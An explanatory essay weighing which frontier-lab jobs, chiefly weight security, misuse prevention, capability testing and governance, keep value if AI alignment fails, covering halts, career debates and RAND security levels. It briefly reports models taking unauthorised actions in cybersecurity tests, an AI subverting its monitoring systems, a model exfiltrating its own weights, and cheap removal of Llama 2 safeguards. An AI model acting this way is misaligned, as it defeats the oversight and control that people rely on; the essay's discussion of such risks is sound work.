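# Which jobs at frontier AI companies are worth doing if alignment fails

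## What it means for a lab job to keep its value if alignment fails

Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They aim to build systems that match or outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making such a system reliably pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Nobody yet has a method known to work at that level, and some people who worry about this join the labs to look for one.

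Others expect alignment to fail, meaning that no adequate method will exist by the time somebody could build superhuman AI. Anyone who expects that has little reason to take an alignment research job, and less reason to take most of the others. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), judges that the vast majority of lab jobs mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI sooner. These include jobs in sales, marketing and HR as well as the research that makes models stronger. The few remaining jobs involve protecting the model from theft, preventing its users from doing serious harm, measuring what it could do, and administering the company's rules for releasing it.

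### The four kinds of job

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can remove its safeguards. Weight security is the work of stopping outsiders, insiders or the model itself from copying the weights out of the company. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose weights are published for anyone to download. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* describes ways to steal weights that range from exotic attacks on the chips to an employee copying files to a personal account.

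Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer*, which pays $405,000 to $485,000 a year, is a job of this kind. The engineer runs experiments, each lasting about six months, on defending against nation-state attackers. In one, the company builds a mock research environment under extreme isolation and measures how much the isolation reduces productivity. In another, even the company's own researchers can use the model only through an interface, with no access to the raw weights. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* is a more conventional job with the same pay, and covers the encryption, credentials and access controls around the weights.

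Misuse prevention stops users from getting a model's help with serious harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), the analyst reviews accounts and content flagged by the company's systems, decides what action to take, escalates novel or severe cases, and tells engineers about errors in their detection software. The job pays $285,000 to $330,000 and can include work on weekends and holidays. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 Anthropic openings for preventing misuse in July 2026, including misuse involving explosives, nuclear weapons and financial scams.

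Dangerous-capability assessment means testing whether a model could do or enable serious harm, whatever its intentions. The tester doesn't have to know whether the model is aligned, which matters to someone pessimistic about alignment. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) designs ways to measure risk before and after the company applies its safeguards, in areas including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The job pays $174,000 to $253,000 plus bonus and equity. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* works at an earlier stage, setting out how each kind of disaster could happen so that the tests cover it.

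The last kind is internal governance and policy. Much of this work concerns the company's safety framework, the published rules that link measured capabilities to required safeguards, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* tracks which obligations each model triggers, pushes risk reports through review, confirms before every launch that safeguards and security meet the standard, and takes changes in the rules to the board. The pay, $190,000 to $235,000, is less than half the security engineer's. In another advertisement under the same job title, Anthropic wanted someone who would relish balancing the reduction of catastrophic risk against "staying on the frontier of AI development". The job is therefore partly to administer a compromise, which a pessimist should take into account. Policy staff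 work on rules outside the company. On one Anthropic team, they turn the company's framework into proposals for transparency laws.

Labs also employ people to limit what potentially misaligned models can access and to monitor what they do. This containment work could also keep some value after alignment fails, for as long as the containment holds.

### Three things "alignment will fail" can mean

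Some people use "alignment fails" to mean that alignment is impossible. Yao (2025) makes the strongest form of this claim in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that the project rests on a logical contradiction. In Yao's account, developers use machine learning because nobody can write down every safety rule, but training a safe system would require examples that only a complete list of those rules could supply. Yao adds five mathematical arguments. One is that safe policies (rules for choosing actions) form a set of measure zero, so a policy picked at random would have probability zero of being safe. Another is that checking whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete, which means no known method does it quickly in every case.

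Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a weaker claim. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and denies only that anyone can guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use these systems. Part of the argument relies on results showing that no procedure can decide in general whether a sufficiently expressive system has a given alignment property. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, so restricted systems may still be easy to check.

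That concession makes the proofs a weaker reason for despair. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, but programmers still write programs that stop, and prove that they do. Training also doesn't pick policies at random, so it might still find a safe one even if safe policies have measure zero. The proofs are strong evidence that no method can verify alignment in every system, but much weaker evidence that nobody can carefully build one aligned system.

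Someone may still believe on other grounds that alignment is impossible, and that would change which work is worth doing. A pause until researchers solve alignment would never end. Lab work would have lasting value only if it supported a permanent limit on how capable AI may become, or helped society live with systems that nobody can guarantee are aligned. Großmann wants political, institutional and societal measures alongside the technical ones. Of the four kinds of job, governance and policy comes closest to that.

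Another view is that alignment is possible but will not be solved in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties is impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thinks researchers are not on course to solve them by the first critical try, when a system is first powerful enough that a mistake leaves nobody to try again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, therefore argues in the *Summary* (2026) of its governance research for a long moratorium on frontier AI, so that people can come to understand these systems well enough to make them safe. On this view, a job that gives researchers more time, or makes it easier for governments to impose a stop, contributes directly to solving alignment, which it could not do if alignment were impossible.

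Or the speaker may mean only that this company will not do it. 80,000 Hours thinks labs differ a good deal in how responsible they are, though commercial pressure makes them behave more alike. Its evidence about OpenAI includes the resignations of several senior members of the company's "superalignment" team in spring 2024, who cited a lack of support. The team had reportedly not received the share of computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it, and the company dissolved the team after the resignations.

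Someone who distrusts one lab in this way could instead do alignment research at a better one. A job at the distrusted lab makes sense only if its value doesn't depend on the company's general direction. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems meets this condition and that communications work clearly doesn't. Governance work might meet it in part, because one company's rules can influence another's. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, for example, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But if the careless lab reaches superhuman AI first, a careful competitor's alignment method may come too late to help. Distrusting one lab then amounts to believing that alignment won't be done in time, unless something holds the careless lab back.

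### Better years or a better ending

Suppose someone is certain to build misaligned superhuman AI, and that it will take control from humans. If a security engineer keeps a model's weights from foreign spies, but the engineer's own company goes on to build the misaligned system, the engineer has only changed who holds the weights for a few years. MIRI makes the same point about countries, arguing that even if the United States won the race to superintelligence, the models "would immediately or eventually end up with the power".

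The same goes for misuse, although the years beforehand matter a lot to the people living in them. In an essay that Axios quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a serious risk of a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Stopping such an attack would do more good than nearly anyone does in a career, even if the people saved had only five years left. But the time remaining limits that good. Preventing misuse is also an odd reason to join a frontier lab if, as the pessimist believes, the lab is helping to shorten that time.

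A job at a lab keeps its value after alignment fails only if things could still go well. The clearest way they could is through a halt, meaning an enforced stop or long delay in building more capable AI, by one company, one country or many. In MIRI's account of how a halt might happen, governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for monitoring AI projects and shutting them down. A disaster they recognise as a warning might then lead them to use it for a short pause, possibly in one country to begin with. The pause would give them time to arrange a lasting global moratorium, which would still allow narrow AI for purposes such as medicine. To enforce the moratorium, they would monitor advanced chips, restrict the publication of better algorithms and steer key researchers towards safer work.

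Lab jobs in security, verification and testing all matter to this plan. 80,000 Hours points out that a negotiated pause is very difficult if nobody can secure and independently verify AI systems, because the signatories cannot confirm what the others are building and running. A halt that binds the known labs also does little to stop someone who has already stolen a copy of the weights. MIRI warns that there may be no early disaster to alert governments, so they might have to rely on test results when deciding whether to act.

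A delay that falls short of a halt counts as a route only if it leads to one. Otherwise it adds years, which is good, but only in the way that preventing an attack is good. Delay is worth counting because MIRI estimates that the machinery for an off switch could take years to build, and political support may come late. Governments could reach agreement during an extra year, though the year could also pass without anyone using it.

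A job can also keep its value because the pessimist may be wrong. In the forum discussion *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, one commenter replied to a run of gloomy posts that problems nobody yet knows how to solve always look impossible, which is a fair but limited point. If alignment succeeds, the failure case never happened, but people have to choose jobs before they know the outcome, and someone who is fairly sure of failure should still give the remaining chance its due weight. A late success would be harder to use for a lab whose model weights had been stolen, or for a world recovering from an engineered pandemic. This route has a weakness as a reason for choosing between jobs, because it supports alignment research at least as well as it supports any of the four kinds of job here. A pessimist who relies on it heavily is mostly no longer reasoning from the expectation that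 alignment will fail.

### The value of a job in the failure case

These considerations fit into one line. The value of a job in the failure case is the chance that a route opens, times the worker's effect on its success, plus the harm prevented in the meantime, minus the acceleration cost and the legitimation cost. In symbols:

V = p × e + h − a − l

- p is the chance that a route opens. For a halt, this means that stopping becomes a live political possibility.
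- e is the worker's effect on whether the route then succeeds, multiplied by what success would be worth.
- h is the harm that the worker prevents in the meantime.
- a is the acceleration cost, the harm the job does because it brings more capable AI sooner.
- l is the legitimation cost, the harm the job does because it makes the company seem safer or more deserving of trust than it is.

If there are several routes, each has its own p and e, and the products are added together. All effects are marginal, meaning the difference one person makes by taking the job rather than not taking it. If the next applicant would do the work equally well, e and h shrink towards zero, and so do the downsides. 80,000 Hours doubts that this reduces the effects much in practice. An offer is some evidence that the company expects the person to do better than the runner-up, whether the work is useful or harmful.

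Both downsides appear in the labs' own job advertisements. In its advertisement for *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, OpenAI describes mitigating its models' risks as "paramount" to its ability to keep deploying them safely, so the person who builds the safeguard also helps the product ship. Anthropic wants policy staff who will "build trust with policy stakeholders", which is harmful only if the company doesn't deserve that trust.

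If p is zero, V comes down to h − a − l, and the job is worth doing only if the harm it prevents in the remaining years exceeds what it costs. That is a hard test for a job at a company whose main business is building more capable AI. Raising p brings the first term back, but it makes the costs heavier too. Faster progress leaves less time for a halt to become possible, and a company that looks safe gives governments less reason to impose one. Someone who pins everything on a halt should therefore worry more about a and l than someone who only wants to prevent attacks in the meantime. (What numbers to put in is a separate problem, and p in particular is a guess.)

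The formula also shows why some work that resembles the four kinds loses most of its value. 80,000 Hours warns that whoever controls secure, aligned AI could use it to seize power on a global scale. Somebody might take a lab job to prevent that, for example by designing checks on what executives can order a model to do. But if superhuman AI obeys nobody, no group can use it to seize power, and those checks have nothing to prevent. The work still has value for weaker systems. A group could attempt a coup with models that are still controllable, some years before anyone builds one that isn't, and preventing that would count under h.

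## Three views on whether such jobs exist

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether any lab job does more good than harm. Some think that a few jobs do good at almost any company. Others think nobody should take a lab job. A third group gives little weight to the company's overall record and looks at what one more person in a particular role would change. Most of them weren't writing for readers who have given up on alignment, so a pessimist has to discard some of their arguments and give others more weight.

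### A few jobs are good at almost any lab

80,000 Hours is the main defender of this view, although its verdict on lab work in general is "it's complicated". It published its review of lab jobs in June 2023 and substantially updated it in August 2024, drawing on three surveys of people it regards as experts. One survey asked whether people worried about AI should be open to jobs that make models more capable, and the other two were follow-ups. The surveys record these people's opinions and don't measure what the jobs achieve. 80,000 Hours expects gaps in its understanding and warns that the review may soon be out of date.

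It argues that a few roles directly target large sources of risk, such as the theft of models or weak rules for releasing them, so someone in such a role can reduce risk even while the company as a whole increases it. Insiders also have stronger models, more computing power and better information than outsiders, and they can talk to the people whose decisions they want to improve. The roles are hard to fill because they take skill, sometimes years of experience, and a good understanding of both the technology and its dangers.

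Security is the clearest case. In reply to Raemon's forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024), the manager of the 80,000 Hours job board wrote that even a reckless company would not want its model to leak to competitors, and that the world is also better off if it doesn't leak. A security engineer can therefore do useful work without first persuading executives to care about catastrophe. Someone in communications would have to persuade them first, because the job is to make the company's message more convincing, whether or not it is true.

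The other kinds of job do less well on this test. A company has commercial reasons to stop its model from helping with a bombing, though excessive refusals annoy paying customers. It has much weaker reasons to publish an alarming test result, or to obey its own rules when a rival is about to release something better. Whether testing and governance jobs are worth doing therefore depends more on what the company is like. Even in security, the interests overlap only partly. Every lab wants protection from competitors, but protection from a hostile state can slow down the lab's own researchers. Anthropic's isolation experiments are meant to measure that slowdown.

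80,000 Hours goes further in its 2026 review of security careers, saying the work may be the best way for a well-suited person to do good. It also says that most of the worst outcomes from AI would result from security failures. Its examples are a rogue state that steals model weights to carry out cyberattacks, terrorists who bypass a model's safeguards to design a virus, an AI that quietly subverts the systems monitoring it, and a major power whose secret training run sets off an arms race.

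The review opens with Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back in April 2026 because it could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic released a public version, Fable, eight weeks later, and within days the US government forced the company to disable it on national security grounds. For anyone hoping for a halt, this is mildly encouraging evidence that a government can act fast against a single model, but taking a product off the market doesn't stop the research behind it.

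80,000 Hours also uses "AI security" to cover much more than protecting model weights. One branch is verification, which involves tracking advanced chips so that nobody can smuggle them or train a model in secret, and using cryptography and tamper-evident hardware to check what a developer has trained. Verification matters most for a halt, but people can also do this work at government institutes, think tanks, nonprofits and startups. In its review, 80,000 Hours singles out protection against external attackers as especially suited to a job at a frontier lab. Its case for working in security is therefore stronger than its case for joining a lab to do so.

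80,000 Hours calls its claim about security a guess and sets no formal test for it, but its reasoning implies several ways the claim could be wrong. The claim would fail if theft added little danger, perhaps because anyone could soon download an equally capable open-weight model. It would also fail if better security mainly let the company train and sell stronger models sooner. A particular job can also turn out not to reduce risk. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reducing roles towards other roles, and it advises employees to act if their work no longer has the effect they joined for. It wants them to have savings, and friends outside the company, so that they are able to leave.

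### No job at a lab is worth taking

The case against all lab jobs is that the companies mostly produce research that makes models stronger and brings superhuman AI closer, and none of them has a workable plan for aligning it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If the companies have no such plan, people who help with the research are helping to cause a disaster, and the default answer to a job offer should be no.

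Many applicants reply that they would do only safety research. Opponents answer that safety researchers can contribute to the harm without being moved to other projects, because most safety work at labs makes further AI progress possible, or excuses it, without addressing the hard part of alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give the answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique and made chatbots marketable. Scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI, relies on building systems as capable as human researchers before anyone has aligned them. Even a test for dangerous capabilities gives engineers a score to improve. Opponents therefore care whether a lab would notice that its plan was failing and stop, rather than whether it has the best plan, and they can't name a lab that would.

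Opponents also reject the usual reasons for joining. They think junior staff see too little to blow the whistle in time and have too little influence to steer the company. They consider experience a poor reason because the labs hire so selectively that anyone with a research offer can probably already do good research elsewhere. The argument that a worse person would otherwise get the job works only if the applicant would be no better than that person at making AI more capable, would be better at making it safer, and has nothing more useful to do outside the labs. Opponents find the last assumption the least believable because they think a global halt is politically possible and too few people are preparing for it.

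One objection is that a lab without alignment researchers could never build an aligned system, since nobody there would know how to apply the methods outsiders discover. Opponents reply that ordinary engineers at the lab could follow a reliable published method, but that researchers lack both the method and the time to find it. A pessimist doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides are arguing about how alignment might succeed.

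Another objection has more force for anyone who isn't certain of failure. Suppose the labs have a 20% chance of aligning superhuman AI. A researcher who raised that to 20.01% would have done more good than almost anyone in history. But the same researcher might also speed the company up and leave outsiders less time for their own attempts. Let L be the labs' chance of success and N the outsiders' chance, and suppose that the two are independent and that one success is enough. The chance of a good outcome is then

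P = 1 − (1 − L)(1 − N)

If L is 20% and N is 80%, raising L by 0.01 percentage points raises P by only 0.002 points, because the outsiders would probably have succeeded anyway. A fall of 0.0025 points in N cancels that gain, so losing even a little time could make the job harmful. This result depends on the generous 80% figure. If L is 1% and N is 10%, N has to fall by about 0.009 points to cancel the gain, almost as much as L rises. A pessimist can read N as the chance that outsiders secure a halt, in which case alignment research at a lab is hardest to justify for people who think a halt is likely.

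These arguments mainly concern safety research, whistleblowing and steering, and apply less directly to security staff. The objection that lab safety work leaves the hard part of alignment unsolved doesn't apply to security engineers, who aren't trying to solve it. The objection that safety work makes further progress possible does apply. If a company's framework requires a certain level of security before it may release a stronger model, an engineer who achieves that level removes an obstacle to release. How bad this is depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it would have relaxed the rule, the engineer has made the weights safer without speeding anything up. But if it would have waited, the engineer has shortened a delay that a pessimist wanted.

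Remmelt's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) shows the same unevenness. Remmelt argues that safety researchers can't catch up with engineers who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argues that safety and capability research are entangled, and that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products. These arguments have little to do with keeping thieves out. But his warning that people who study dangerous capabilities inside a lab can give their colleagues ideas for building new ones applies directly to capability testers.

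Raemon finds the case for security jobs at OpenAI "somewhat plausible" and admits to having no decisive argument against them, but would still remove them from the job board. Raemon argues that OpenAI has exploited the goodwill of people worried about AI and should find its own security staff. The post's main charges against OpenAI are its broken promise of computing power to its superalignment team, the agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company, and its chief executive's alleged lack of candour with the company's board.

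This is an objection to recruiting for OpenAI, and Raemon accepts that some unusually skilled people with a clear plan might do good there. The job board's manager kept the listings but said the site had narrowed them to information security and direct safety work. Other critics have complained about listings for jobs with no obvious safety content, such as IT support at OpenAI, and about readers taking a listing on a charity's job board as an endorsement of the employer. In an argument about alignment jobs under Raemon's post, one commenter guessed that an OpenAI "safety" job had a 55% chance of having much to do with existential safety and perhaps a 25% chance of doing more good than harm for existential safety.

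Some people apply the same reasoning to current lab employees and call on them to quit. The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* asks them to resign at once and supplies a resignation email. One commenter replied that anyone who replaced them would be almost as good at making models stronger and would care far less about the risk, so concerned staff should stay until enough of them are ready to demand a pause together. Others proposed a strike or a union, though one feared that a union would put salaries ahead of survival.

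The most prominent call came in September 2026 from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff haven't absorbed what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff understand it well but are locked in a race to get there first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. Fortune (2026) credited him with giving up the money and making it easier for other researchers to speak, but described his message as less valuable than it could have been.

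Coxon's resignation is weak evidence about the four kinds of job. He worked on training models, which 80,000 Hours also tells people to avoid unless they have great confidence in the company. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, publicly agreed with much of what he said about the danger but did not announce that they were leaving, so people who share a view of the risk evidently draw different conclusions about where to work.

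Opponents of all lab jobs would have to reconsider if a lab recognised that its alignment work was failing and stopped building stronger models for that reason. Raemon would reconsider OpenAI if Sam Altman, its chief executive, left. To a lesser degree, Raemon would also reconsider if senior leaders admitted how the company had gone wrong, held people accountable, and said what evidence would make them change course on scaling. A new safety team or another set of promises would not change Raemon's view, because OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good.

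### The person's effect matters more than the company's

People who judge a job by its marginal effect accept, as a first guess, that if a company does more harm than good, each new employee adds to the harm. But they don't think this settles whether a particular job is harmful, because one person's work can counteract the employer's overall effect, as a safety officer's does at a badly run mine.

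Someone who holds this view can believe that the technology has more than a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, that no lab has an adequate plan, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them to continue, and still consistently take a job at one. The labs will carry on whether or not that person joins. Whether the company does net harm affects how suspicious an applicant should be, but it doesn't decide whether the job is worth taking.

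An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours estimated how much one person contributes to faster progress. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by about a six-thousandth. If the whole field's work brought powerful AI a year closer, an average researcher's share would be about an hour and a half. This understates the effect of lab staff, who have far more computing power than the average conference author. 80,000 Hours is also wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical actions. The same reasoning also shrinks the benefits of a job, since one engineer among hundreds may contribute only a small share of a lab's security.

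Some opponents want concerned people to work only on a halt, and to do so from outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist one. One reply is that most plans for a halt use the time to learn how to make AI safe, so some people should be learning that now, and that it would be rash to rely entirely on a halt that lasts indefinitely. This is a weak argument for someone pessimistic about alignment, because if alignment is impossible, the research can't reach its goal, and if alignment is possible but won't be solved in time without a halt, most of the useful research would happen during the halt.

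The other answer holds even for someone pessimistic about alignment, because labs are better placed than outsiders to make a halt more likely. They can set an example in testing for danger, publish credible evidence from models that nobody else has, and support regulation that would bind them. An employee who helps with any of these is working toward a halt from inside a lab.

How much that is worth depends on what the company does when publishing results would hurt its business. A lab loses almost nothing by publishing mildly worrying results, but results alarming enough to justify a halt would threaten its revenue and share price. Even people who defend lab work on these grounds are wary of plans that need a company to accept crippling losses. A pessimist should give most credit to work that would reach governments even if the executives preferred that it didn't, such as tests that an outside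 body can repeat.

The marginal view has a moral difficulty too. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even when someone else would do it anyway. Many people also face the same decision. If a thousand safety-minded people each conclude that their own effect is positive, one lab gains a thousand talented employees, and governments and nonprofits lose them. Each person has treated the other 999 decisions as fixed, although all of them followed the same reasoning.

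The person who estimates a job's effect also has a stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours notes that lab employees tend to believe in their company's decisions, since people who don't are less likely to work there. It adds that newcomers may come to take the risks less seriously for social reasons. Pay that rewards staying makes some people leave later than they think they should. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

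Someone who judges a job by its marginal effect can think it worth doing even if the company does net harm. They would be wrong if the work changed nothing, if the company buried their findings or moved them onto its products, or if they could have done more good elsewhere. Outsiders can see little of this, so it makes sense to write down before joining what would show that the job isn't worth doing. A capability tester might decide which results the company must disclose, to whom and by when, and resign if it doesn't.

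### Where the disagreement lies

For a pessimist, the most important question is whether the work helps bring about a halt, which depends on what is preventing one. If governments don't want a halt, a security engineer contributes little, and the people who recommend working on policy are right. If governments would agree to a halt but can't trust each other to keep to it, security and verification matter a great deal, as 80,000 Hours argues. Both obstacles exist today. Governments have to want a halt first, but the technical work takes years, so somebody has to start it before anyone knows whether governments will use it.

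People also disagree about whether insiders change what a company decides. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response to such concerns, took steps to pause training while they investigated cases in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. This is some evidence that staff can influence a lab, though the incidents alone gave both companies enough reason to pause. The change was also small, since OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Governance jobs depend heavily on this kind of influence, much more than weight security jobs do.

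People also disagree about whether these jobs speed the company up. 80,000 Hours thinks jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk do so less than most lab jobs, and that some might even slow it down. Opponents think anything that helps a lab operate helps it advance. One commenter under Raemon's post suggested that speed may not be the worst harm for people who consider the technical research hopelessly behind. They might accept losing some years if the public became alarmed earlier and had longer to campaign for new policies. That argument could excuse a product that frightens people into action, but not work that speeds the company up out of public view.

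Whether a job misleads the public depends partly on what the employee says in public. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and Nolan quotes him as saying that more senior employees are more concerned. Nobody who read that would be reassured about Anthropic. Other employees can also say publicly how far they endorse their employer, but most security engineers and enforcement analysts never address the public. The public hears about their work through the company's claims to be secure and responsible.

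The remaining question is whether the person could do the work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours points to nonprofits that develop tests for dangerous capabilities (METR and Apollo Research), the US and British government institutes for AI, and think tanks such as RAND. A capability tester or policy specialist who turns down a lab can therefore do similar work outside it, usually with less access to the models. But only people with access to a lab's systems can secure its model weights, so someone who wants to protect them would have to do a different job outside the lab, such as writing security standards or designing ways to verify what chips are doing.

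## Protecting model weights from theft

Security staff at a frontier lab try to keep the weights from criminals, disloyal or coerced employees, foreign states, and the model itself. Criminals are the weakest of these attackers, but they still get into large companies. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$, some of whose members were apparently teenagers, broke into the chipmaker Nvidia by tricking people and took source code and the logins of 71,000 employees. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, compares this with China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter. Chinese state hackers first broke into the aircraft's less secure suppliers, used them to reach others, and took enough to help build a similar plane.

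Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team in 2022 and went on to run Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI systems. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an interview with Filan, he explained that a stolen model is more useful than stolen aircraft plans because a country with the plans still needs factories and experienced builders, while a thief with the weights and enough computers can use the model at once. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. Ladish's group removed them from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars.

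Labs now watch their own staff too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tents. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring employees. In the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people with false identities keep applying for jobs there, and that hostile states could pressure staff after they join.

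Much of the daily work would be similar to security work at any technology company. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for security applicants, describes sorting reports of software flaws, getting engineers to fix the flaws, and running a program that rewards outside hackers for finding more.

Other measures are peculiar to models. The weights are a huge file, so a company can put a physical limit on how fast data leaves the building. If the file has size S and the limit is b, copying it out takes at least

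t = S / b

If the weights take up two terabytes and outgoing data is limited to one megabyte per second, stealing them takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Such a strict limit suits a data centre used only for research, because one that serves millions of customers sends out much more data. Ten megabytes of source code would get out in ten seconds under the same limit, so Ladish thinks source code is much harder to protect than weights.

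A company can also prevent any single employee from copying the weights by requiring several people to approve any change to the systems that hold them. The number of approvers should be larger than the number of spies the company fears it has.

### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field describe a lab's security with a scale from a 2024 report by the think tank RAND. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and proposes a set of defences that would roughly achieve each.

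| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunists who attack many targets at once, for example with ransomware or mass phishing |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups such as Lapsus$, and some insiders |
| SL4 | Most state operations, but not a top state's highest priorities |
| SL5 | The most capable states, even when the lab is one of their highest priorities |

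The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends partly on how much the attacker wants what the company has. SL4 might protect a company that ranks 400th on China's list of targets, to use Ladish's example, but a frontier lab can't expect to rank that low. In September 2026 China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. Still, a spy agency that singles out two models probably wants to know more about them.

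It is also hard to tell whether a company has reached the top of the scale. Ladish couldn't name any organisation that was clearly at SL5, even among intelligence agencies. A security engineer who sees no break-in doesn't know whether the defences worked, nobody tried, or somebody got in unnoticed. Ladish compared leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets with publicly known break-ins and found that most of the targets weren't among them.

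*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for data centres at SL5, the highest security level. The June 2026 version has 43 controls and is meant to get labs to SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing, because companies have to plan those years ahead.

### Where the companies stand

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, and he expected Anthropic to reach SL3 that year. Lisa Thiergart made a similar estimate in the talk *Security*, adding that a few advanced labs might be starting on SL4. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier labs at roughly SL3.

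The latest reports are slightly worse. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said they were not fully at that level.

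Anthropic objects that RAND made these assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact level. But Anthropic said in its own August 2026 risk report that its defences were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop them.

The known security lapses are less serious than stealing a model. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic began its limited release. They could use the model, which is different from having a copy. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies, but gave no example.

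Companies promise some protection for model weights in their safety frameworks, but the promised level is often modest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison, found that 11 companies had made commitments on weight security, while nine had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security levels from SL2 to SL4 and did not recommend SL5 for any model. It reserved SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement.

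Anthropic had promised that models in a class it calls ASL-3 would have defences against employees who tried to steal the weights. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and doesn't mean RAND's SL3.) In May 2025, about a week before announcing that these protections were in place, the company narrowed the promise to exclude employees with access to systems that process the weights. Those employees are the best placed to steal a model. Anthropic described the change as minor, but outsiders can't check whether it was minor without knowing how many people have such access.

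A later forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, raised a different problem. Google and Amazon host Claude in their data centres, so a team at either company could probably take the weights if its executives approved. Someone on Anthropic's side replied that the May change had put this threat out of scope.

The May change suggests that a lab will relax a security rule when a model is ready for release, so an engineer who helps the lab meet the rule probably isn't speeding up the release. But the engineer can't count on the rule to get unpopular security measures approved.

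### What secure weights could do after alignment fails

Abbey Chaver, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that this kind of work matters most if nobody solves alignment before AI becomes dangerous. This is an unusual claim about a job at an AI company, and there are several arguments for it.

The simplest argument for protecting weights is that a thief could undo a halt. Ladish imagines developers who have extremely powerful models and choose not to make them stronger. Someone who stole the weights would get the model at its present strength, and if they also stole the source code, they could train a stronger one without any of the developers' caution. On this argument, the source code and the ideas behind it matter more than the weights. RAND calls these ideas algorithmic insights. It has extended its five security levels to cover them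 and lists 44 ways of attacking them. It considers them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across so many people and places, but doesn't think the task is hopeless.

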